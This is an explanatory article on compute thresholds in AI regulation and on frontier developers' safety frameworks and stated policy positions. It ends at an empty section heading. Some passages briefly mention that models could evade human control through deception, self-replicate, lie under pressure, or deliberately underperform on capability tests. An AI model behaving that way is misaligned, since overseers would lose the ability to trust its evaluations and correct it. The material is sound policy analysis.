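# Frontier AI developers' public positions on compute-threshold regulation

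## What a compute threshold is and how a company takes a position on one

A compute threshold is a legal rule that subjects an artificial intelligence (AI) model to regulation if its developer used more than a set amount of computation to train it. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced such a rule in the United States in October 2023. The European Union included one in its AI Act the following year, and legislators in California, New York and several other states have since drafted their own. The rules are aimed at frontier AI developers, the small group of companies that train the largest and most capable general-purpose models. These include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok). The companies have supported some of the measures, fought others and stayed quiet on several.

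### FLOP and training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output, by exposing it to data. Training compute is the total number of operations that a developer's chips perform to train the model.

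The total is easy to confuse with a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a speed of up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip running for a week performs a total of about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Almost all the thresholds that developers and legislators debate are totals, but a few rules use speed. Alongside its threshold for models, Executive Order 14110 had a reporting rule for computing clusters with fast networking that were capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). That rule applied to anyone who possessed such a cluster, whatever they trained on it.

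Lawmakers also have to decide which stages of training to count. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large amount of data, then refine it in post-training, for instance by fine-tuning it on smaller, more specialised data. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation together. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually used around 1 per cent as much compute and regulators would struggle to re-measure every fine-tuned version. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because newer post-training methods can use significant compute of their own. Pre-training once made up 90 to 99 per cent of the total, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research organisation Epoch AI.

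### What 10^26 operations take

The American measures mostly use 10^26 operations and the EU uses 10^25. A simple formula, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out for cases where the hardware is known, turns those numbers into chips, days and dollars:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40 per cent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, 10^26 operations need 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 20,000 such chips would finish in about 145 days. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $139 million. A model trained with 10^25 operations would need about 7 million chip-hours, which would take the same cluster about two weeks and cost about $14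 million.

The chip in the example corresponds to Nvidia's H100. Nvidia lists the SXM version at 1,979 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit formats common in training, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Without sparsity the speed halves, as Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* notes. That gives 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second, about the speed the example assumes. The 40 per cent figure is also reasonable. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large distributed runs, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1, which the company trained on H100s. Across Epoch's range, the bill falls from about $185 million at 30 per cent to $111 million at 50 per cent.

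The weakest assumption is the price of $2 an hour, which was roughly the market rate for an H100 in January 2026. By August the rate was close to $3, according to Silicon Data figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. At $3 the same run costs $208 million. Renting on demand, without a long contract, costs more. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported that the cloud provider Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price to $4.50 from 1 October 2026. At that price the run would cost more than $310 million. Heim and Koessler put a run of 10^26 operations at only $70 million. They assumed $1.80 an hour, which they called optimistic, and their total implies a utilisation of about 70 per cent, well above what Epoch treats as normal.

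The spread in cost estimates could have determined whether California's SB 1047 of 2024 applied to a model. The bill would have covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, which developers would have calculated from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. A model just over 10^26 operations would have fallen outside the bill on Heim and Koessler's figures but under it on those in the example. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a model would have been covered if the rent was above about $1.44 an hour.

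None of these sums includes salaries, failed runs or experiments, so the full cost of developing such a model is higher.

### Why lawmakers count compute

Lawmakers wanted to regulate models that might cause large-scale harm, but nobody can measure that potential directly before a model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, calls a threshold "a simple decision rule" that compares a measurable quantity with a fixed value. It treats the choice of quantity as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Compute is a candidate because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more computation make fewer prediction errors. Fewer errors tend to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater potential for harm. Heim and Koessler accept that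 each of these links is loose, call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk, and defend its use mainly on practical grounds.

One practical advantage of compute over test scores or user numbers is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. The developer can do this without knowing how its hardware will perform, by counting operations from the model's design. For a standard language model, Epoch AI's rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data, so a model with a trillion parameters that passes once through 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations. Because the estimate is available early, a law can impose duties before the model exists. SB 1047 would have done so, and SB 53, the narrower Californian law that followed it in 2025, covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a large enough model.

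Compute is also hard to hide. With a given design and algorithm, a developer that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold generally gets a weaker model, whereas it could deliberately do badly on a capability test without weakening the model. If a company rents its chips, the cloud provider can see how much computing it uses without seeing the model or the data. Regulators have made little use of this information from cloud providers, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the existing rules rely on figures developers report themselves. The EU allows developers to estimate their compute from hardware records or from the model's architecture, within a 30 per cent margin of error, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

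Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold exempts small firms, universities and most start-ups. *EngGPT2* (2026) estimates that the full training of its open model took about 250,000 chip-hours and cost €500,000. The pre-training, on A100 chips, cannot have exceeded about 2.6 × 10^23 operations even at full speed, roughly a fortieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. This protection weakens as chips improve, though. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation per dollar doubles about every two years for machine-learning chips, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

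Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as an "initial filter" to identify which models need a closer look, and that capability tests should then determine which safeguards those models need. EU law already uses a similar filter for online platforms, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks. Critics reply that smaller models can catch up through better algorithms and more computation at the time of use. There is enough evidence for this objection to warrant separate discussion.

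### Scope, presumption and combined tests

The same compute threshold can serve different legal purposes. Executive Order 14110 used one to define its scope. Companies had to report to the federal government only if they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, regardless of what models above or below that threshold could do. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule, also used 10^26 operations to define its scope, by identifying "controlled models".

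The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and hence poses systemic risk, unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk. A much lower threshold helps determine whether the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply at all. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or certain other content.

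Other measures combine a compute threshold with a financial one. SB 1047 added the cost of the model, and SB 53 added the revenue of the company. A cost test exempts cheap models regardless of who makes them, while a revenue test exempts small companies even when they train very large models. SB 53 exempts small companies only in part, since every developer above 10^26 operations has some duties and those with annual revenue over $500 million have considerably more.

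The table compares the main measures. The state entries are based on the legislature's analyses and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

| Measure | Date | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | More than 10^26 operations | Notify the government of training; report on security of the model; share results of safety tests | No longer in force |
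| EU AI Act | Enacted June 2024 | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption), or designation | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; cybersecurity | In force; AI Office supervision from August 2025, fines from August 2026, models already on the market by August 2027 |
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost; also covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 (June 2024 text) | Safety and security protocol; ability to shut the model down; risk assessment; outside audits; incident reports within 72 hours | Vetoed September 2024 |
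| California SB 53 | September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier tier above $500 million in annual revenue | All: transparency report, incident reports. Heavier tier: publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments | Signed into law |
| New York RAISE Act | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Final text: 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Signed into law |
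| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Similar structure to SB 53 and RAISE | As in SB 53, plus compulsory evaluation by third parties | Approved by June 2026 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Pending | Same test as RAISE | Similar to SB 53 | Under discussion, June 2026 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Pending | Over $5 million in compute for the model and over $100 million for the developer's models in a year | Safety protocol; third-party evaluation | Under discussion, June 2026 |

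Michigan's bill sets no FLOP threshold. CSIS reads the bill's low cost threshold as an attempt to cover cheap but capable models such as DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

It is uncertain which developers' models exceed these thresholds. CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data as of May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. But developers often do not publish their training compute, and Epoch's estimates have wide margins of error, from a factor of three for those it rates "confident" to about thirty for those it rates "speculative". With margins this wide and only a factor of ten between the European and American thresholds, the count can be wrong about individual models. It may also miss models for which Epoch has no estimate.

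### How a company takes a position

A registered position is the best evidence of where a company stands on a particular bill. California's legislature invites companies and other organisations to file a formal label, such as "support", "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended", and committee staff list the results. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September that year, listed Anthropic in support and three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, as "oppose unless amended". Staff warned that some positions might be out of date because the latest amendments had appeared only late the week before. A label applies to one version of a bill and comes without reasons, so "oppose unless amended" could mean that a company wants a single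 clause changed or the whole bill rewritten.

To learn a company's reasons for its position, one has to read a signed letter. A letter on the company's behalf can show which provisions it accepts and which it wants removed, although the writers choose their arguments to persuade the legislator who receives it. It also matters who signs. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter on the right to warn the public about AI risks, and the committee's analysis of SB 1047 opens with it. That letter is evidence of those employees' views, not of OpenAI's view of the bill.

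Executives' remarks and personal signatures need similar care. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It mentions no law or threshold. An OpenAI statement from the same period came closer to the subject, saying that at some point it might be important for the most advanced efforts "to agree to limit the rate of growth of compute". This was a general view about the future, and it left the company free to oppose any later bill. Such remarks are most useful when compared with what the same company did once a bill was proposed.

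A company that signs a code makes a public commitment, but usually to something other than a compute threshold. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that providers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, which the EU had already adopted. A company may sign because the Code is the easiest way to comply with a law it disliked, and a company that refuses must still comply some other way. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported Meta's refusal to sign in 2025, but that refusal doesn't establish Meta's view of the 10^25 presumption. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 AI companies signed in May 2024, are even further removed from legislation. Companies can also publish their own proposals, as Anthropic did in 2025 with a framework it recommended to legislators for the largest models and developers. A proposal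 shows what rules a company would accept if it wrote them, and perhaps what it hopes to get instead of something stricter.

Much of the opposition comes through trade associations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (June 2024) named the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of the bill, but no individual AI developer. Members may not all agree with a position their association takes, even if they did not stop it, and a member can let the association oppose a popular bill while keeping its own name off the list. Positions are more closely tied to members' views at the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models. The Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* accepts compute as a useful proxy "for now", would prefer thresholds closer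 to models' capabilities, and asks for common rules on how to measure compute. That is good evidence of a position all its members could accept.

Silence is the weakest evidence of a company's position. A company missing from a committee's list may be indifferent or divided internally, may be relying on its trade association, or may have lobbied in private. One can conclude only that it took no public position.

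A company can oppose a law without opposing its compute threshold. Besides setting a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down, which CSIS describes as one of the bill's most controversial provisions. It also placed obligations on auditors and operators of computing clusters and created a state agency to oversee developers. A letter against the bill might concern any of these. With SB 53, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by removing compulsory audits, raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed models below the compute threshold from the bill, which made the FLOP count more central to it. Industry pressure seems to have focused mainly on the duties and the revenue test, and the committee's list of concessions includes no change to the 10^26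 threshold.

Some developers have criticised compute as a measure. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from the Canadian AI company Cohere, warns that developers might game a compute threshold and that regulators might scrutinise models above it that are no riskier than those below. Even so, its suggestions include thresholds that change over time and a clearer method of counting FLOP.

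## What the developers' own safety plans said about compute

OpenAI was writing about limits on compute eight months before Executive Order 14110 introduced a compute threshold in the United States. It and its main competitors later published safety plans, which describe how a developer will manage severe risks from its models. The early plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used compute only to decide when a model had changed enough to need another round of tests, and based safeguards on what the model could do.

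### OpenAI's proposals of 2023

OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* on 24 February 2023, using AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI thought that developers like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. It added that, at some point, outsiders might also need to review systems before training began, and the most advanced developers might need to agree to slow the growth of the compute they used. It also wanted major governments to have insight into training runs "above a certain scale".

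OpenAI's proposal for government insight came closest to what the executive order later required, since companies would tell the government about large training runs without needing its permission. However, OpenAI did not specify how large those runs would be, and it described the limit on compute growth as a voluntary agreement among developers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further on 16 May 2023, when he testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a crucial threshold of capabilities. A company that registers only has to notify the government, while a company that needs a licence can be refused one. In his spoken answers he chose licensing, telling Senator John Kennedy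 that he would create an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away, according to Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing. He also wanted models to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether they could replicate themselves, and independent experts to audit the results.

Senator Jon Ossoff then asked how a law should define what it covers. Altman replied that the easiest way would be a compute threshold, which would have to move up or down as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold, which he called harder to do but more accurate, and gave the examples of models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. The Washington Times (2023) reported the same preference. Altman thus accepted a compute threshold as workable before any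 government had adopted one, and he named a weakness that critics still raise. He also wanted to leave smaller companies, open-source models and researchers alone. When Senator Mazie Hirono questioned the idea, he said the licensing scheme was meant for systems approaching AGI and that the models of the day did not need it.

Six days after the hearing, Altman and fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority over any effort above a threshold of capability "or resources like compute". It would be able to inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. The founders thought that tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. Companies could begin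 by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. The founders wanted no licences or audits below the threshold. The February essay had suggested limiting the growth of compute. In May the founders instead suggested a yearly limit on the growth of capability, and compute became mainly a way for a regulator to find out who was building such systems.

These were proposals to governments and rivals, and they did not bind OpenAI. Altman also moved away from licensing. At another Senate hearing in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval of models in advance would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025). Fortune (2025) contrasted that testimony with his call for a licensing agency two years earlier.

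### Frameworks built on capability levels

A safety framework is a more specific plan that ties levels of capability to the safeguards each requires. Anthropic published the first, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. ARC Evals (now METR), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, helped write it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level had its own security and release requirements. Anthropic promised that if its models reached a level before it had the matching safeguards, it would pause training until it did.

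OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. In the second area, for example, a model would rate medium if it gave existing experts meaningful extra help in creating a known threat, and high if it did so for anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. OpenAI intended to rate each model before and after adding safeguards. It would deploy a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the company's leadership decided, and the board of directors could reverse the decision.

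Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework set Critical Capability Levels in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model that reached one of these levels could, without additional safeguards, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. As in Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans, a large amount of training compute did not put a model into a higher category.

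### Effective compute and the decision to test again

A model changes continuously over months of training, but thorough tests for dangerous capabilities take time and staff, so a developer has to decide how often to run them. If the developer waits too long between tests, the model might pass a dangerous level unnoticed. One solution, based on scaling laws, is to test again whenever compute has grown by a set factor. Because raw compute doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms, the three companies counted effective compute instead.

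Anthropic gave a definition in the October 2024 version of its policy. Effective compute has grown by a factor of K if a model's performance has improved by as much as it would have if the developer had simply scaled up the original training compute K times. When better algorithms act as a multiplier on hardware, the calculation is

growth in effective compute = growth in FLOP × gain in algorithmic efficiency

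Suppose a developer last tested a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, and its successor uses 6 × 10^25, or 1.5 times as much raw compute. Suppose the company has also improved its training methods, so that the old methods would have needed 1.4 times as many operations to reach the same performance. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of 1.5 × 1.4, or 2.1. OpenAI's plan required new tests after that much growth, but Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's did not unless enough time had passed.

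| Developer and plan | New tests after growth in effective compute of | Other triggers | Tests as compute rises from 10^24 to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta), December 2023 | More than 2x | Any non-trivial change in capability; a major algorithmic breakthrough | 6 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0, September 2023 | 4x | Every three months | 3 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | 6x | Every three months of progress in fine-tuning | 2 |

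The last column holds algorithms constant and leaves out the other triggers. The three-month rules would probably have required more tests at Anthropic and Google DeepMind than the column shows, because large training runs are months apart.

The reported testing intervals of 2x, 4x and 6x are right, but the companies did not commit to them equally firmly. Google DeepMind described its interval as an aim. OpenAI promised to test before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute grew more than 2x. Its own summary, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, promised tests "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". The full document required more, but it left OpenAI to judge what counted as non-trivial. OpenAI also promised to test versions of the model that it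 had fine-tuned for misuse, so that the results would reflect the worst case it knew of.

A longer interval also means that the tests have to give earlier warning. With a 6x interval, effective compute can grow almost sixfold between rounds of tests, so the developer has to set its warning level low enough that a model that has just passed would not become dangerous with that much growth. This works only if capability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute. Mowshowitz thought the biggest danger of OpenAI's step-by-step approach was that "something discontinuous happens", and a sudden jump in capability between two tests would be an example.

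Effective compute is also harder to measure than FLOP. A developer must estimate how much its algorithms have improved by comparing the performance of different models, and the answer depends on the tasks it chooses. In programming, a new method might help as much as tripling the compute, while in biology it might help very little. OpenAI's 2023 framework did not explain how the company would do the calculation, and outsiders could not easily check a company's result.

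### How a testing interval differs from a legal threshold

An interval is a ratio between a model and the last one the developer tested, whereas a legal threshold is a fixed amount. In the example above, the successor, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, was due for new tests at OpenAI but would fall below the 10^26 threshold that most of the American measures use. It would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, but its predecessor already did, so the extra compute would not change its legal category. Gains from better algorithms would not count either, because the legal thresholds measure only operations.

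The two rules also have different consequences. When effective compute passed the interval, the developer had to run tests, and any further safeguards depended on the results. In California, a company's duties begin when it passes 10^26 operations, whatever its tests show. In the EU, even a provider that disputes the presumption must notify the Commission. A company can also change its own interval at any time.

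OpenAI's framework describes a hypothetical case in which staff discover a much more effective way of prompting models, and a model still in training is now expected to reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI would stop training that model until it had safeguards that would bring the rating down to high. The discovery uses no additional training compute, so it would not trigger a law's FLOP threshold.

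A developer could therefore rely on effective compute internally and oppose a fixed compute threshold in law without contradicting itself, but it would have a harder time arguing that compute is unrelated to risk.

### The Seoul commitments and the plans of 2025

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were among the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each framework had to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Companies could define their thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other relevant factors. The commitments did not set a compute threshold, and they defined frontier AI by comparison with the most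 advanced existing models.

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework that February. The company identified outcomes it wanted to prevent in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, then assessed whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause them. Meta would stop developing a model whose risk it judged critical and would not release one whose risk it judged high, but it could release one with moderate risk. These release limits matter more for Meta than for its rivals because it has released many models with open weights, which anyone can download and the company can't then recall. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that Meta's plan had helped shape OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track.

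Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from the same month, covers weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, and uses general benchmarks as an early sign that a model needs closer assessment. xAI issued a draft safety plan in February 2025 and a fuller version in August. xAI set numerical limits on test scores. One is that a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Neither company bases its capability or risk levels on a FLOP count.

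### The versions in force in 2026

Anthropic kept the 4x figure when it rewrote its policy in October 2024, but it measured the growth through automated tests in areas relevant to risk and lengthened the time-based trigger from three months to six. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a much larger change. Anthropic rebuilt the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, and it dropped the original policy's strongest commitment, a promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

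Google DeepMind has kept its Critical Capability Levels and sharpened their definitions. In its September 2025 update, the company described early-warning evaluations as the core of its risk assessment and said it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025). It introduced Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains in version 3.1, released on 17 April 2026.

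OpenAI has changed its plan more than once. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from 15 April 2025, has only two levels, High and Critical, and tracks three areas: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys a High model, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defends the two lower levels that OpenAI dropped, arguing that they helped readers compare models. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the tracked areas, and Fortune (2025) reported that it would address persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models.

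Fortune also noted that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models, whereas its previous limit was medium. That change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 version already allowed OpenAI to release a model initially rated high once safeguards had lowered its rating to medium. A larger concession was that OpenAI might release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

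Version 2 links testing to deployment and also includes evaluations during development. One reason OpenAI gave for the update was that advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm". If so, a developer can make a model considerably more capable without crossing a FLOP threshold. Effective compute handles this problem better, provided the developer measures it by performance.

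Since May 2026 OpenAI has also had a document written specifically for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the framework that California's SB 53 requires and as a public summary for the EU's Code of Practice. It covers the models that those laws cover, so legal compute thresholds help determine its scope. It says that the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

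The two documents set similar capability levels. For cyberattacks, the top two of the Frontier Governance Framework's three tiers closely match High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. Their definitions of harm differ more. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer Frontier Governance Framework also includes harmful manipulation, which overlaps with the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. But OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and still thinks monitoring after release may be the best way to handle it.

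In early August 2026, OpenAI used its Preparedness Framework to assess Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. For a model at that level, version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

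## The 2023 US executive order and its reporting threshold

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of the order instructed federal agencies on matters ranging from algorithmic discrimination to AI's effect on jobs, but Section 4.2 required companies to tell the government about their largest models and computing clusters. It used counts of operations to decide which were large enough to report. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have made the reports routine.

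### What section 4.2 required

The reports concerned "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, are trained on broad data, work in many contexts, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from exploiting its dangerous capabilities.

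The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing such a model or showed an intent to. The reports had to cover:

- any current or planned training, and how the company protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

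The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to include in their reports any results they had on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These are close to the areas OpenAI chose for its Preparedness Framework seven weeks later. A company that followed a plan like OpenAI's would already have run most of the relevant tests, so its extra work would mainly be writing up and submitting the results.

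Most of the definition depends on what a model can do, which a company cannot know before training it. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to set and regularly update the technical conditions that identify which models and clusters are covered. It also set interim figures, including the threshold of 10^26 operations that American legislators later copied.

Commerce kept the figure when it proposed a permanent rule in September 2024, but changed some of the other conditions.

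| | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Same figure, through a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, networking above 100 Gbit/s, in a single data centre | More than 10^20 operations per second without sparsity, networking above 300 Gbit/s, no single-site condition |
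| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |

The biological threshold, 10^23 operations, is a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26. A model trained on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences, can be much smaller than a chatbot and still help someone design a pathogen, which is presumably why the order singled it out. On the assumptions used earlier for an H100 chip (40 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour), 10^23 operations take about 69,000 chip-hours and cost about $139,000, which a university laboratory could afford. The claim that a compute threshold spares small organisations is therefore true of the general threshold but not of the biological one.

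The threshold for clusters, by contrast, was very high. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second without sparsity, so a cluster needed about 100,000 of them to qualify, or about 50,000 if the owner counted the sparse speed that Nvidia advertises. The order did not specify which speed to use, so it was unclear whether a cluster of 70,000 chips qualified. The proposed rule specified speed without sparsity.

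The two triggers also applied to different activities, owning a computing cluster and training a model. A cluster of 20,000 H100s has only a fifth of the speed at which the order required reporting, so its owner would not have had to report it. But a company could use that cluster to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and would then have had to report the model.

Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models that could help in cyberattacks. Until Commerce chose its own test, the same numbers applied as for the developers' reports, so a model counted only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the order's definition. This part rested on emergency economic powers, a different legal basis from that of the developers' reports.

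### The Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden needed an existing statute under which he could demand information from private companies. He chose the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the President powers to keep American industry ready to supply the national defence. These include obtaining information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what industry could contribute. Biden's order gave the task of collecting the information to the Commerce Department, where it went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), better known for export controls.

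BIS explained its reasoning in the proposed rule, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September 2024. Makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI, and BIS expected the most capable models to improve their products further. The government therefore needed to know how many companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable, and whether attackers could disable or manipulate them. It also needed to know about dangerous capabilities, because an adversary might use them against the United States.

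This reasoning is strongest for models that defence contractors might buy. It is weaker for a consumer chatbot, where the case depends on what an adversary might do with the model. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the reports, urged Congress to authorise them explicitly in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). That would have given the reports a firmer legal basis and made them harder for a later president to cancel.

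The choice of statute also limited what the government could do with the reports. Section 4.2 let Commerce collect information but not stop a training run or forbid a release, as the licensing agency Altman proposed could have done. Because the Act protects business information, the reports were confidential, so the public could not check which companies had filed them or what they contained.

### Reactions at signing

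Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the order "another critical step forward in the governance of AI technology" in a collection of favourable reactions that the White House (2023) published the day after the signing. He also said the order built on the voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House. The Business Roundtable (2023), an association of chief executives, said on the day of the signing that it appreciated the administration's focus on AI and encouraged policymakers to work closely with business.

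Both statements endorsed the order as a whole, and neither indicates a view on the 10^26 threshold. The White House chose whom to quote, so a developer's absence from its collection is not evidence of disagreement.

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

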